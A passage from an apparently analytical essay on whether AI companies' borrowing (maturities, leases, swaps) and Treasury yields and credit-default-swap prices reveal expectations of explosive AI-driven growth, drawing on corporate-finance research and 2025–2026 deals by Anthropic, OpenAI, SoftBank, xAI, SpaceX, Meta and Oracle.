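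The Japanese investment company SoftBank has committed close to $65 billion to OpenAI and borrows to fund that investment. In September 2026 it offered $10 billion and €1 billion of notes maturing in 3.5 to 7.5 years, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank launches $11 billion bond sale to fund OpenAI investment* (2026). SoftBank's credit rating is below investment grade, and the yield on its existing notes due in 2031 had risen from 6.7% in January to 8.2%.

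Lenders were wary of OpenAI shares as collateral too. *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks on a $10 billion loan against SoftBank's stake stalled, and that SoftBank reopened them by offering a corporate guarantee. SoftBank eventually got the money. But if banks hesitated to lend against OpenAI's shares, few of them would probably give OpenAI itself a loan that matures in 2066.

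### Anthropic's short debts and long commitments

Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. At the end of June it had $6.2 billion of debt, all in convertible notes held by Amazon, which can turn into shares instead of being repaid in cash, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). In September, Anthropic enlarged its revolving credit line to $15 billion for five years. The line has a floating interest rate, with a margin that ranges from 0.75 percentage points if the company is rated A to 1.25 points if it is rated BBB-. None of the three main rating agencies had published a rating for Anthropic when it filed.

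Anthropic can issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Broadcom, which supplies AI chips, has committed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent for equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these notes normally carry a fixed interest rate of 9%, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of certain terms. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. At 9%, $100 of unpaid rent would become $156 of debt after five years.

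Separate companies that buy chips and rent them to Anthropic borrow larger amounts. One of these deals, Project Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and Broadcom guaranteed most of it. Another, Project North Star, is worth about $60 billion. Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal* describes it as $42 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first and guaranteed by Broadcom, and $18 billion of junior debt, which depends on Anthropic's payments under five-year chip leases. The investment firm Blackstone was to take half of the junior debt at a 10% coupon, when borrowers with similar ratings were paying around 7% in public markets.

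The price of the unguaranteed debt fairly indicates how lenders saw Anthropic in 2026. Some refused to buy the junior part of Big Sky because Anthropic wouldn't show them detailed accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Those who bought it received 8.5%. Lenders who want 8.5% to 10% for debt backed by a five-year lease would presumably want much more for an unsecured 40-year bond.

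Anthropic's other commitments last much longer than its debts. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The commitments include a 20-year lease on a data center campus in Kentucky, which Cape Fear Advisors traced through the filings of the campus's owner, TeraWulf, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

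If the rent is fixed, a 20-year lease has much the same effect as a long fixed-rate loan. Anthropic gets the use of a building and pays set amounts for two decades, whatever happens to interest rates. This commitment would not appear in a list of its debts alone. The lease is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects interest rates to do, because the owner of a data center often needs a long lease to get financing for construction. It does suggest that Anthropic expects to want the computing power in the 2040s, or at least was willing to promise to pay for it.

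Most of Anthropic's cash has come from investors. The company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed to go public, by thezvi's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November, it completed an initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale added $26 billion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026).

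Anthropic's share sales, like Meta's, fit poorly with a confident belief in explosive growth. But Anthropic was choosing between selling shares that investors were eager to buy and issuing junior debt at 10%, while Meta could still borrow for 30 years at 7.5%. Anthropic also had far more obligations than earnings, so heavy fixed payments could have bankrupted it if growth came a year or two late.

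### xAI before and after it joined SpaceX

xAI, Elon Musk's AI laboratory, went from borrowing as a risky start-up to borrowing as part of a highly rated company within a few months. In March 2025 it acquired the social network X, whose 2022 takeover had left $13 billion of debt, and it borrowed another $5 billion that June (Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026)). With its weak credit, it could sell only junk bonds and leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. Together, X and xAI would have paid about $1.8 billion in interest in 2026 on $17.5 billion of debt, a rate of just over 10%.

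SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and replaced its debt with a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a borrower until permanent funding is ready. SpaceX then obtained investment-grade ratings and sold $25 billion of bonds in June. The bonds had maturities of five to 30 years and coupons of 5.35% to 6.65%, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Falls Overnight*. Interest on them came to about $1.5 billion a year, or 6% of the amount borrowed.

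Musk ran xAI before and after its merger with SpaceX, and his beliefs about AI probably changed little in those months. But the merger let lenders rely on income from satellite internet subscriptions and government launch contracts, and SpaceX sold 30-year bonds as soon as it had access to the investment-grade market. It also sold four shorter maturities, so the 30-year bonds don't show that it was betting on higher interest rates. Still, xAI's earlier debt would have been a poor guide to how long its owner was willing to borrow.

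Even with its new rating, SpaceX had more trouble borrowing for long terms than for short ones. Demand was strongest for the shortest maturities, and its ten-year notes carried a spread of 1.4 percentage points, about 0.4 points more than similarly rated companies paid (The Standard's *SpaceX's US$25b notes offering for debt repayment, AI faces greater skepticism*). By October, SpaceX was raising another $40 billion at much higher rates. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports expected rates of 7.75% on debt backed by chips and 8.3% on the lowest-rated part.

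### When lenders choose the maturity

Borrowers and lenders agree on a debt's maturity together, so it can reflect the lender's limits as easily as the borrower's beliefs. This creates a selection problem. The companies that can sell 40-year bonds are mostly large, profitable businesses with several sources of income, while those most committed to rapid AI progress tend to be young, with short records and huge obligations. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Yet ranking companies by debt maturity would suggest that Meta expects explosive growth sooner than Anthropic does.

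Suppose, with made-up numbers, that companies free to choose would take long-term debt 80% of the time if they expect explosive growth and 40% of the time if they don't. They would then borrow short-term 20% and 60% of the time, respectively, so if such a company borrows short-term, the odds that it expects explosive growth fall to a third of what they were. But if lenders offer only five-year debt, both kinds of company will have five-year debt, and we can't infer anything about their expectations from the maturity.

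A laboratory with strong confidence in AI might also prefer short debt until its credit rating improves, even if lenders offered it something longer. If it expects to succeed, it also expects lenders to trust it more in a few years, which should lower its credit spread. The refinancing of X and xAI cut their interest rate by more than four points, close to the top of the range of 2 to 4.5 points by which long-term real rates might rise if people came to take transformative AI seriously. If xAI had fixed its rate at 10% for 30 years, with no cheap way to repay early, it would have been protected against a rise in market rates but would have missed a similar fall in its own spread.

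Interest-rate swaps would be better evidence of what these companies expect. Anthropic had enough cash to post collateral for a large swap that fixed a rate for 30 years, and it wouldn't have needed anyone to lend to it for that long. If a laboratory made such a bet with a swap far larger than its floating-rate debt, its weak credit rating couldn't explain the choice.

The selection problem doesn't explain Meta's four-year lease on Hyperion. Meta could easily have signed a ten-year lease, and investors were willing to lend to it for 40 years. Its decision to pay extra for the shorter lease is therefore better evidence against a confident belief in explosive growth than anything in the debts of Anthropic, OpenAI or CoreWeave.

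## Reasons to borrow long that have nothing to do with AI growth

Companies sold 30- and 40-year bonds for decades before they were building AI data centers, and economists have several theories about why. If an ordinary motive explains the technology companies' bonds as well as a belief in explosive growth does, the fourth premise fails. At least two motives do. Companies try to match their debts to the life of what they buy, and they fear refinancing at a bad time. These motives explain the longest bonds less well, and demand from pension funds and insurers probably accounts for some of those.

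Finance chiefs mostly give the same reasons. John Graham and Campbell Harvey sent a questionnaire to more than 4,000 companies in 1999 and published the results in 2001. *A Gap-Filling Theory of Corporate Debt Maturity Choice* (Greenwood, Hanson and Stein, 2010) reports that matching debts to assets was the factor respondents cited most often when choosing a maturity. In the survey, 63.5% called it important or very important, and 49% said the same about borrowing long to avoid refinancing in "bad times".

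### Matching debts to the life of assets

Borrowing for as long as an asset lasts avoids two problems. If a company pays for a 30-year building with five-year debt, it has to refinance five times before the building wears out, at rates nobody knows in advance. If it pays for six-year chips with a 30-year bond, it still owes interest for 24 years after it has scrapped the chips.

Geelen, Hajda and colleagues (2023) model this idea in *Asset Life, Leverage, and Debt Maturity Matching*. In their model, a company borrows when it buys equipment and pays off the debt as the equipment ages, so that it can borrow again for the replacement. Companies with longer-lived assets should therefore have longer-term debt, and each company's debt should get shorter as its equipment ages. Geelen and colleagues found both patterns among listed American companies between 1975 and 2018.

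Their results also help explain why earlier researchers who compared different companies found that debt maturities matched the useful lives of assets, while others who followed the same companies over time did not. The age of a company's assets can explain why its debt gets longer or shorter, but their useful life can't, because it hardly changes from year to year.

However, companies match their debt maturities to the lives of their assets only loosely. The companies' assets had average useful lives of roughly five to 25 years, but their average debt maturities were only about four to eight years. The effect of aging equipment was about half as strong in large companies as in small ones, probably because large companies replace some of their equipment every year. The main sample left out research-intensive industries such as software and computers, but the results for aging equipment were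 similar when Geelen and colleagues added them.

Data centers combine assets with very different lives. Companies usually write off AI chips over about six years, while the buildings and power supply can last for decades. Suppose, as an illustration, that 60% of the money buys equipment that lasts six years and 40% pays for buildings and power connections that last 30. The average life is then

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 30 = 15.6 years.

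The technology companies' bond sales in 2025 and 2026 mostly had average maturities between 13 and 19 years. A treasurer who cared only about matching debt maturities to asset lives could have chosen almost the same mix. If equipment made up 70% of spending, the average asset life would fall to 13.2 years, so a shift towards chips could also explain some of the shortening of maturities in 2026.

A company can also buy chips with its own earnings and use long bonds only for buildings. Meta's long-term borrowing, for example, was probably modest compared with what it was building. It expected to spend as much as $72 billion in 2025. If a third of that went on long-lived assets, they would have cost $24 billion, more than twice the $11 billion of 30- and 40-year notes that Meta sold that October.

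The clearest examples of matching debt maturities to asset lives are outside the companies' own bonds. CoreWeave's loans against chips last five or six years. The Hyperion bonds pay for buildings, power and cooling, and Beignet repays them gradually over about 24 years, much as a company in Geelen and colleagues' model would. Matching is a weaker explanation for Meta's notes due in 2065, since few data centers are likely to run for 40 years without rebuilding. It doesn't explain a 100-year bond at all.

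The economist Stewart Myers, whose 1977 paper Greenwood and colleagues cite for the matching principle, also gave a reason for growing companies to borrow short. Suppose a company owes $100 in ten years and its existing business will be worth $70 by then. A new project would cost the shareholders $30 and add $50, bringing the total to $120. After the company repaid its lenders, the shareholders would get back only $20 of the $30 they put in, so they would turn down a project worth $20 more than it costs. Economists call this debt overhang. If the old debt fell due before the decision, the company could settle with its lenders first and then raise new money.

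A company that expects explosive growth should also expect many profitable projects, which on this argument is a reason to keep its debt short-term. The effect is negligible for Meta or Alphabet, whose businesses are worth many times their debts, but it could matter for a heavily indebted AI company. Only 9.5% of the finance chiefs in Graham and Harvey's survey said such concerns affected their choice of maturity.

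### The danger of refinancing in a slump

Short-term debt is risky for a company that can't be sure of replacing it. In a 1991 model by the economist Douglas Diamond, a company with good prospects can refinance short-term debt on better terms once lenders recognize those prospects. But lenders can also refuse to renew the debt and force the company to sell assets that would be worth more if it kept them.

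A company that fears a slump in AI spending therefore has a reason to borrow long. Suppose the slump comes after five years, when lenders won't renew data center debt, and the company loses $30 on each $100 it has to repay because it must sell assets in a hurry. In the earlier example, a 30-year bond cost $5.47 more than five-year debt by that date. Ignoring any change in interest rates, the long bond is worth the extra cost if

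p × 30 = 5.47, so p = 18%,

where p is the probability of the slump. A company that expected rates to jump to 10% needed to put the chance of the jump at about 13% to make the same choice.

An interest-rate swap would help tell the two companies apart. The company worried only about refinancing could swap its fixed rate for a floating one, which would probably fall in a slump, while the company expecting explosive growth would keep the fixed rate.

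Oracle's experience shows how much a long bond can protect a borrower when its borrowing costs rise. At the 8.65% Oracle paid in November 2026, the 40-year notes it sold in September 2025 would be worth about 72 cents on the dollar. Most of Oracle's gain from locking in the lower rate came from lenders trusting it less, which a believer in an AI boom would hardly have been betting on. Oracle sold $2 billion of the 40-year notes, and a treasurer who foresaw this in 2025 would have sold more.

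Diamond's model also predicts that the safest borrowers choose short debt because they have little to fear from refinancing, those in the middle choose long debt, and the riskiest have to borrow short because nobody will lend to them for longer. The technology companies fit this prediction loosely. Microsoft, the safest, borrowed heavily for five years or less in October 2026, while Oracle, the weakest, sold nothing longer than 20 years the next month. Meta, safer than Oracle but rated below Microsoft, sold a larger share of 30- and 40-year notes in 2025 than either company did in its autumn sales that year or the next. But differences in their need for cash could easily produce the same pattern.

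### Why good news favors short debt

Optimism about AI can also be a reason to avoid long bonds. Managers who know that their company is safer than lenders think will not want to lock in today's credit spread for decades. The economist Mark Flannery showed in 1986 that long debt can therefore be a bad sign about the borrower.

In a simplified version of his argument, two companies look the same to lenders, but their managers know that one is slightly safer. If lenders knew too, they would charge the safer company 5% and the other 5.1% (both made-up rates). Each company needs money for ten years, and lenders will learn which one is safer in year five.

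1. Lenders assume that only the safer company will choose five-year debt, so they charge 5% for it and 5.1% for ten-year debt.
2. By borrowing for five years and then refinancing, the safer company saves 10 cents a year on each $100 for ten years, or $1 in total.
3. The riskier company could do the same, but it would save 10 cents a year only until lenders learned the truth, or 50 cents in total.
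4. Borrowing twice means paying bankers' fees twice. If the second fee is between 50 cents and $1, only the safer company borrows short, and the lenders' assumption is correct.

The example works only because the difference in safety is small. If the fair rates were a full percentage point apart, the second fee would have to be between $5 and $10 per $100 to keep the riskier company from copying the safer one, far more than banks charge large companies. When fees are low, both companies borrow short, and investors can't tell from their maturities which one is safer.

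Flannery's motive gives a hyperscaler that believes in transformative AI a reason to borrow short, while the hope of locking in interest rates before they rise gives it a reason to borrow long. Meta's 40-year notes had a credit spread of 1.1 percentage points in October 2025. Even if lenders later came to consider Meta as safe as the US government, waiting would have saved it at most 1.1 points a year. Long-term rates might rise by 2 to 4.5 points if people came to take transformative AI seriously, so a confident believer at Meta should still have preferred the long bond. For a start-up with weak credit, like xAI before its merger, short-term debt could easily be the better choice.

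By November 2026, the spread on Meta's 30-year notes had reached 2.2 percentage points and Meta was selling more short-term debt. Its managers may have thought that lenders had become too pessimistic and would soon charge less. If so, they borrowed short because they were confident in the company, and the shorter maturities would not be evidence that they had lost faith in AI.

Baker, Greenwood and Wurgler (2003) note in *The maturity of debt issues and predictable variation in bond returns* that only 9% of the finance chiefs in Graham and Harvey's survey said they borrowed short because they expected a better credit rating. Flannery's argument is a reason to doubt that long debt signals optimism, but it probably explains few of the maturities companies actually choose.

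### Lenders who want long bonds

Pension funds and life insurers owe money decades from now. If interest rates fall, they need more money today to cover those payments, and long-term bonds protect them by rising in price at the same time. They may therefore buy long-term bonds even when shorter ones offer a better expected return. Governments issue most long-term bonds, and when a government sells fewer, companies can profit by selling more.

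Greenwood and colleagues' model describes how a company responds. In simplified notation,

f = z − c/k

where f is the share of its debt that is long-term, z is the share it would choose if long and short debt had the same expected cost, and c is the extra expected cost of long debt. The last symbol, k, measures how much it hurts the company to depart from z, for instance by taking on more refinancing risk. Suppose z is 40% and long debt is expected to cost half a percentage point less than short debt, so c is −0.005. A company with a weak balance sheet and a k of 0.1 raises its long-term share to 45%. A strong company with a k of 0.02 raises it to 65%. The model therefore predicts that companies like Alphabet and Microsoft will adapt most readily to what investors want.

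In American data from 1963 to 2005, companies borrowed longer when the government borrowed shorter, and the reverse. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that companies filled 30% to 40% of the gap left by the government, and that companies with strong balance sheets responded most. Hedge funds were too small to fill it instead. At the size of the market in 2005, absorbing a typical swing in the maturity of government debt would have required them to buy $423 billion of long bonds with borrowed money. That trade had about a 1% chance of losing $98 billion or more in a year, and funds specializing in bond arbitrage had $28 billion in total assets. Companies have to borrow anyway, so they only need to change the maturity of their debt.

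Greenwood and colleagues count any debt of a year or more as long-term, which seriously limits the use of their evidence for our purposes. *The Determinants of Long‐Term Corporate Debt Issuances* examines very long corporate debt directly and similarly concludes that highly rated companies sell more of it when long-term Treasuries are scarce. One of its tests uses the Treasury's 2001 decision to stop selling 30-year bonds, which left a gap in the supply of long-term bonds that had little to do with companies' own needs.

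Recent Treasury borrowing does not explain the technology companies' choices very well. In 2025 the Treasury kept the size of its note and bond auctions steady and covered changes in its borrowing needs with bills, which mature within a year. If companies were making up for a shortage of long-term Treasuries, they should have shifted towards long bonds, but 30- and 40-year notes made up a smaller share of the notes Meta sold that year than in 2024. One borrower is a poor test of a theory about the whole market, but there was no sign of a shortage in prices either, since 30-year Treasuries yielded 0.4 percentage points more than ten-year ones in June 2026.

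Federal debt was also only 22% to 49% of GDP in the period Greenwood and colleagues studied, compared with about 100% now. Even when the Treasury relies heavily on bills, it now sells far more long bonds than it did then.

Britain had a shortage of long-term bonds in 2005. A new law made pension funds value their promises using long-term bond yields, and the funds rushed to buy these bonds as protection. Greenwood and colleagues report that the yield on a government bond due in 2055 fell to 0.48%, compared with a past average of 3% for long-term real rates. The British government and British companies responded by borrowing for longer, so the companies' long maturities reflected a change in pension law.

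The same kind of demand is a good explanation for why Alphabet's sterling bonds were much longer than the dollar bonds it sold that week. Gizmodo reported that pension funds bought the 100-year bond. The 50-year dollar notes that Alphabet sold in November 2025 would suit similar investors. However, the 100-year bond's interest rate was more than 6%, which made it much less of a bargain for the borrower than long British debt had been in 2005.

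A 100-year bond protects a pension fund from falling rates only slightly better than a 40-year bond does. At Alphabet's coupon, a 100-year bond has a duration of about 16, only slightly more than that of Meta's 40-year notes. The buyers may have cared more about locking in a 6% yield for as long as possible. Alphabet could offer them that at little extra risk to itself, whatever it expected from AI.

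### Whether companies can time interest rates

Many companies try to time interest rates. In Graham and Harvey's survey, 46% of finance chiefs said low interest rates were an important factor in deciding when to issue debt, and 29% said they borrowed short while waiting for long-term rates to fall. Large companies were especially likely to try. There is much less evidence that companies succeed.

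Baker and colleagues found that between 1953 and 2000, American companies tended to borrow long-term before periods when long-term bonds earned low returns, so the borrowing turned out to be cheap. After the 25% of years when companies borrowed the smallest share of their debt long-term, Treasury bonds beat Treasury bills by an average of 21.8 percentage points over the next three years. After the 25% with the largest share, bonds trailed bills by 5.2 points.

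Companies could time their long-term borrowing using public information. Baker and colleagues found that inflation, the real short-term interest rate, and the gap between long and short rates predicted much of the difference in returns between long-term and short-term debt. When these three measures were high, long bonds did well afterwards, and companies borrowed a smaller share long-term. The record is short, since 47 years contain only about 15 separate three-year periods.

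*Can Managers Successfully Time the Maturity Structure of Their Debt Issues?* (Butler, Grullon and Weston, 2004) argues that managers' apparent skill at timing debt maturity came from one historical event. In the early 1980s, the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker brought down inflation, and the government began to run large deficits. Long-term Treasuries returned an average of 2.3 percentage points a year less than bills before 1982, but 6.7 points more afterwards. Companies also began to borrow a smaller share of their debt long-term. Two series that each shift once, in opposite directions, will be correlated across the whole period even if they are otherwise unrelated.

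To show this, Butler and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random series with the same shift built in and no other connection between them. In these pairs, a one-standard-deviation increase in the long-term share was followed, on average, by a fall of 2.5 percentage points in the next year's bond returns, compared with 2.4 points in the real data. When they allowed for the shift in the real data, the companies' choices no longer predicted returns.

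This is strong evidence against the original result, but weaker evidence that companies have no skill. With the shift of the early 1980s set aside, a modest skill at timing would be hard to detect in about 50 yearly observations. Butler and colleagues also tested whether an investor could have used the companies' choices to forecast returns in real time. They found no sign of it, but they acknowledge that the test had little power in such a small sample.

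Newswise's *Corporate managers fail to predict interest rates* describes a study by Barry and co-authors that also suggests managers don't succeed in timing their borrowing to interest rates. The study initially found some sign of successful timing, but this disappeared when the researchers accounted for the size and length of the debts and the rights to repay them early.

Greenwood and colleagues later offered a compromise. Companies may really borrow at the cheaper maturity, but only because they respond to the government's public choices about its own debt. In their data, the maturity of corporate debt predicted bond returns less well once they controlled for the maturity of government debt. None of the three papers shows that companies know something about future interest rates that investors don't. The historical record doesn't rule out such knowledge, but it is no reason to presume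 it whenever a company sells a long bond.

Companies also make a bet on rates when they choose between fixed and floating debt. Faulkender (2005), in *Hedging or Market Timing?*, found that this choice, after including the effect of swaps, depended largely on the slope of the yield curve when the company borrowed. He attributed this to speculation or shortsightedness rather than an effort to reduce risk. When long-term rates are well above short-term ones, a floating rate lowers this year's interest bill and raises reported profits. The extra profits help some companies meet analysts' forecasts (WashU, *Timing interest rates helps some firms meet analysts’ forecasts*). In the same article, Faulkender argues that a company's treasury department is unlikely to have better information than the hedge funds and banks on the other side of its swaps.

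In a later study, *The Two Sides of Derivatives Usage*, Chernenko and Faulkender (2011) separated hedging from speculation more carefully. They followed 1,854 companies for up to ten years, and treated lasting differences in how companies used swaps as more likely to reflect hedging and short-lived changes as more likely to reflect speculation. By that standard, a company that suddenly fixed the interest rate on far more of its debt than usual would be more likely to be betting on rates than one that had always fixed the rate on a large share.

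The technology companies have not followed the pattern that Faulkender found in 2005. Long-term rates were above short-term rates throughout the period in which they borrowed, yet Alphabet sold 93% of its August 2026 dollar bonds at fixed rates, and Microsoft sold 92% of its October bonds at fixed rates. BNN Bloomberg reported that technology companies were swapping floating rates for fixed ones, which suggests that they weren't undoing this choice afterwards. They gave up some short-term profit to make their interest costs certain, as a company that expected rates to rise would do.

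Large companies were already limiting their exposure to interest rates before the AI boom. *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Interest Rate Derivatives to Hedge?* (Covitz and Sharpe, 2005) examined companies' debts and swaps in 2000 and 2002. Smaller companies tended to have more debt that exposed them to changes in interest rates, and they used swaps to offset that exposure. Larger companies limited their exposure mainly through their choice of debt. A preference for fixed rates at Alphabet or Microsoft may therefore reflect only the usual caution of a large company.

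## What bond prices say about the lenders' expectations

Long-term fixed-rate bonds lose value when interest rates rise sharply. *Long-Term Treasury Yields Jump as Bloodied Bond Market Gets Edgier about Inflation* (Richter, 2026) reports that the 30-year Treasuries sold in March 2020, when yields were near 1%, had lost more than half their market value by July 2026, when yields were above 5%. A similar rise would cause heavy losses for the lenders who bought Meta's notes due in 2065, so their purchase might suggest that they don't expect one.

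But a lender could expect a jump and still buy, since pension funds use long bonds to protect themselves against falling rates. Suppose a fund has promised its members $5.50 a year for 30 years and $100 at the end, which is what a $100 30-year bond with a 5.5% coupon pays. If the fund held short-term debt instead and rates fell to 3% after five years, it would need about $144 to cover the remaining payments and would have less than $100. The fund might agree with Zuckerberg about superintelligence and still want the bond in case it is wrong. Other buyers plan to sell within months, so they only need an opinion about yields over that period.

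A single purchase therefore reveals little about what the lender expects. Market prices are better evidence, because if investors were confident of much higher rates, they would refuse to lend at today's yields or sell their bonds, and yields would rise.

### The forward rate in today's yields

On 3 December 2026 the ten-year Treasury yielded 5.056% and the 30-year Treasury 5.403%, according to More (2026), in *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*. Together they imply a forward rate for a 20-year loan that starts in 2036:

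1. For each $100 invested, the 30-year bond pays about 35 cents a year more than the ten-year bond.
2. Reinvested at 5.056%, the extra income grows to $4.38 in ten years.
3. The two investments do equally well if the 30-year bond is then worth $4.38 less than its face value, or $95.62.
4. With 20 years left, the bond is worth $95.62 if the market yield is about 5.8%.

A common shortcut is to ignore the yearly coupons and solve (1 + f)^20 = 1.05403^30 / 1.05056^10, which gives a slightly lower forward rate, f, of 5.6%.

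A forward rate of 5.8% is only 0.4 percentage points above the current 30-year yield. Long-term real rates might rise by 2 to 4.5 points if investors in general came to take transformative AI seriously, but there is no sign that they expect anything close to that increase. Chow and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the low real rates of 2022.

Prices could still reflect a small chance of explosive growth. In the earlier example, growth either stayed at 2% or jumped to 30% after ten years. A 13% chance of the jump would put the forward rate about 0.7 points above the ten-year yield, the same gap as in the Treasury yields cited earlier. But if the whole gap is term premium, investors may see no chance of a jump.

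Inflation is easier to separate out than the term premium because the Treasury also sells inflation-linked bonds, known as TIPS. If a ten-year TIPS yields 2.4% and an ordinary ten-year Treasury yields 5% (made-up figures), the two do equally well if inflation averages 2.6%, which traders call the breakeven inflation rate. This rate is close to a forecast of inflation, but it also includes some compensation for the risk that inflation turns out higher. The same four steps, applied to TIPS yields, give a real forward rate, which is more relevant to the argument about AI but still contains a term premium.

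Subtracting today's inflation from a bond's yield is a poor way to estimate its real return, which depends on inflation over the bond's whole life. *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), a German article on Treasuries, calculates that a ten-year yield of 4.93% was about 1.1 points above inflation at the end of November. If inflation averages 2.5% over the decade, the real return will be about 2.4%, more than twice that gap.

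### How yields moved when new AI models came out

The level of yields depends on everything investors care about, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields changed when investors learned something new about AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers the main models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. For each date, they measured how much Treasury and TIPS yields changed from 15 trading days before to 15 after, and again from 30 before to 30 after. Sixteen of the dates were in 2025, so many of these windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the releases near it.

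Yields fell. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release.

To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. They also split the real dates into two groups by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. The table shows how likely random dates were to produce changes as extreme as the real ones, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

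| Releases | Dates | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Forecast moved earlier | 17 | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved later | 13 | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields thus fell mainly around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved further. The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite.

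The September 2025 version of the paper, which covered 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, found a similar fall. In that version, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or come to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, as less likely. Yields fell on corporate bonds as well as government debt.

The same kind of model, applied to the larger sample, implies that an average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these totals may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

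They also tested whether investors had only become less worried about extreme outcomes. Extinction would make an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. But ordinary Treasuries rose relative to TIPS at longer maturities, so something else must have changed as well, perhaps expected inflation.

They think investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they don't claim to know whether investors expect it to raise or lower growth.

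Even that may be too strong. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no consistent movement around the same releases, and it would be odd for a new model to change investors' view of the next 30 years without changing the value of the main supplier of AI chips. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, which may be too soon for outsiders' early access to explain. The evaluation group METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 for only seven days before it came out. Still, the pattern is reasonably robust. It points the same way when Andrews and Farboodi drop any one, two or three dates, although it can lose statistical significance, and it remains after they control for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

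### Open models and the federal budget

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the exercise after adding many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The longer list had 23 open models and 24 closed ones. Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones. With the two groups combined, the effect was roughly zero.

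One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, including to the people who buy safe bonds. In an economic model like Maresca's from 2026, that should push rates up. But the two kinds of AI model are technically similar, and with only about two dozen of each, the difference could easily come from other events at the time. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which fits poorly with the table above. At a minimum, the result depends heavily on which releases a researcher counts.

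PIMCO ran a similar test and found that yields fell by a total of about one percentage point around AI releases. Excluding those days, yields would have risen by two points over the period. The size of the total is as much a reason to doubt the result as to believe it, because it would make model releases one of the main influences on the world's most important bond market.

A more optimistic explanation is that AI growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig, estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of federal debt and, if investors fully priced this in, lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Falling yields could then mean that investors expect more growth. The effect depends on Congress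 keeping the extra revenue instead of giving it away in tax cuts, which it did in the early 2000s.

However, if AI mainly made the government a safer borrower, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened around good news about AI, and it didn't. Neither test is decisive, since AI news may also make companies look safer, but together they suggest that the federal budget is at most part of the explanation.

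Investment data suggest different growth expectations than bond prices do. In a 2026 model cited by Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from technology companies' capital spending and industry forecasts. The people who build data centers may expect more growth than the people who buy Treasuries.

### What the price of default insurance measures

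Lenders have become more worried about the technology companies themselves. The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech's AI spending spills into bond market* (2025) reports that the average credit spread on hyperscalers' bonds rose from 0.5 percentage points in September 2025 to 0.78 in November. By July 2026, the spread on Oracle's bonds due in 2056 was 2.63 percentage points, according to Protos' *Credit default swaps forecast AI bankruptcies*.

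Prices of credit default swaps show a similar pattern. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Five-year insurance on Oracle's debt reached a record 2.88% a year on 15 October 2026, according to Westbrook's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. The approximate prices for other companies that month come from Daily Pakistan's *Tech Giants face AI Reality Check as Borrowing Costs, Credit Risks spike*, except Alphabet's, which comes from Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns*.

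| Yearly cost of five-year insurance | End of 2025 | Late July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.38% | 0.67% | 0.84% |
| Nvidia | 0.50% | 0.82% | 0.90% |
| Meta | 0.56% | 0.95% | 1.04% |
| Oracle | 1.45% | 2.15% | 2.88% |
| CoreWeave | – | 8.55% | over 10% |
| Index of investment-grade companies | – | 0.53% | 0.60% |

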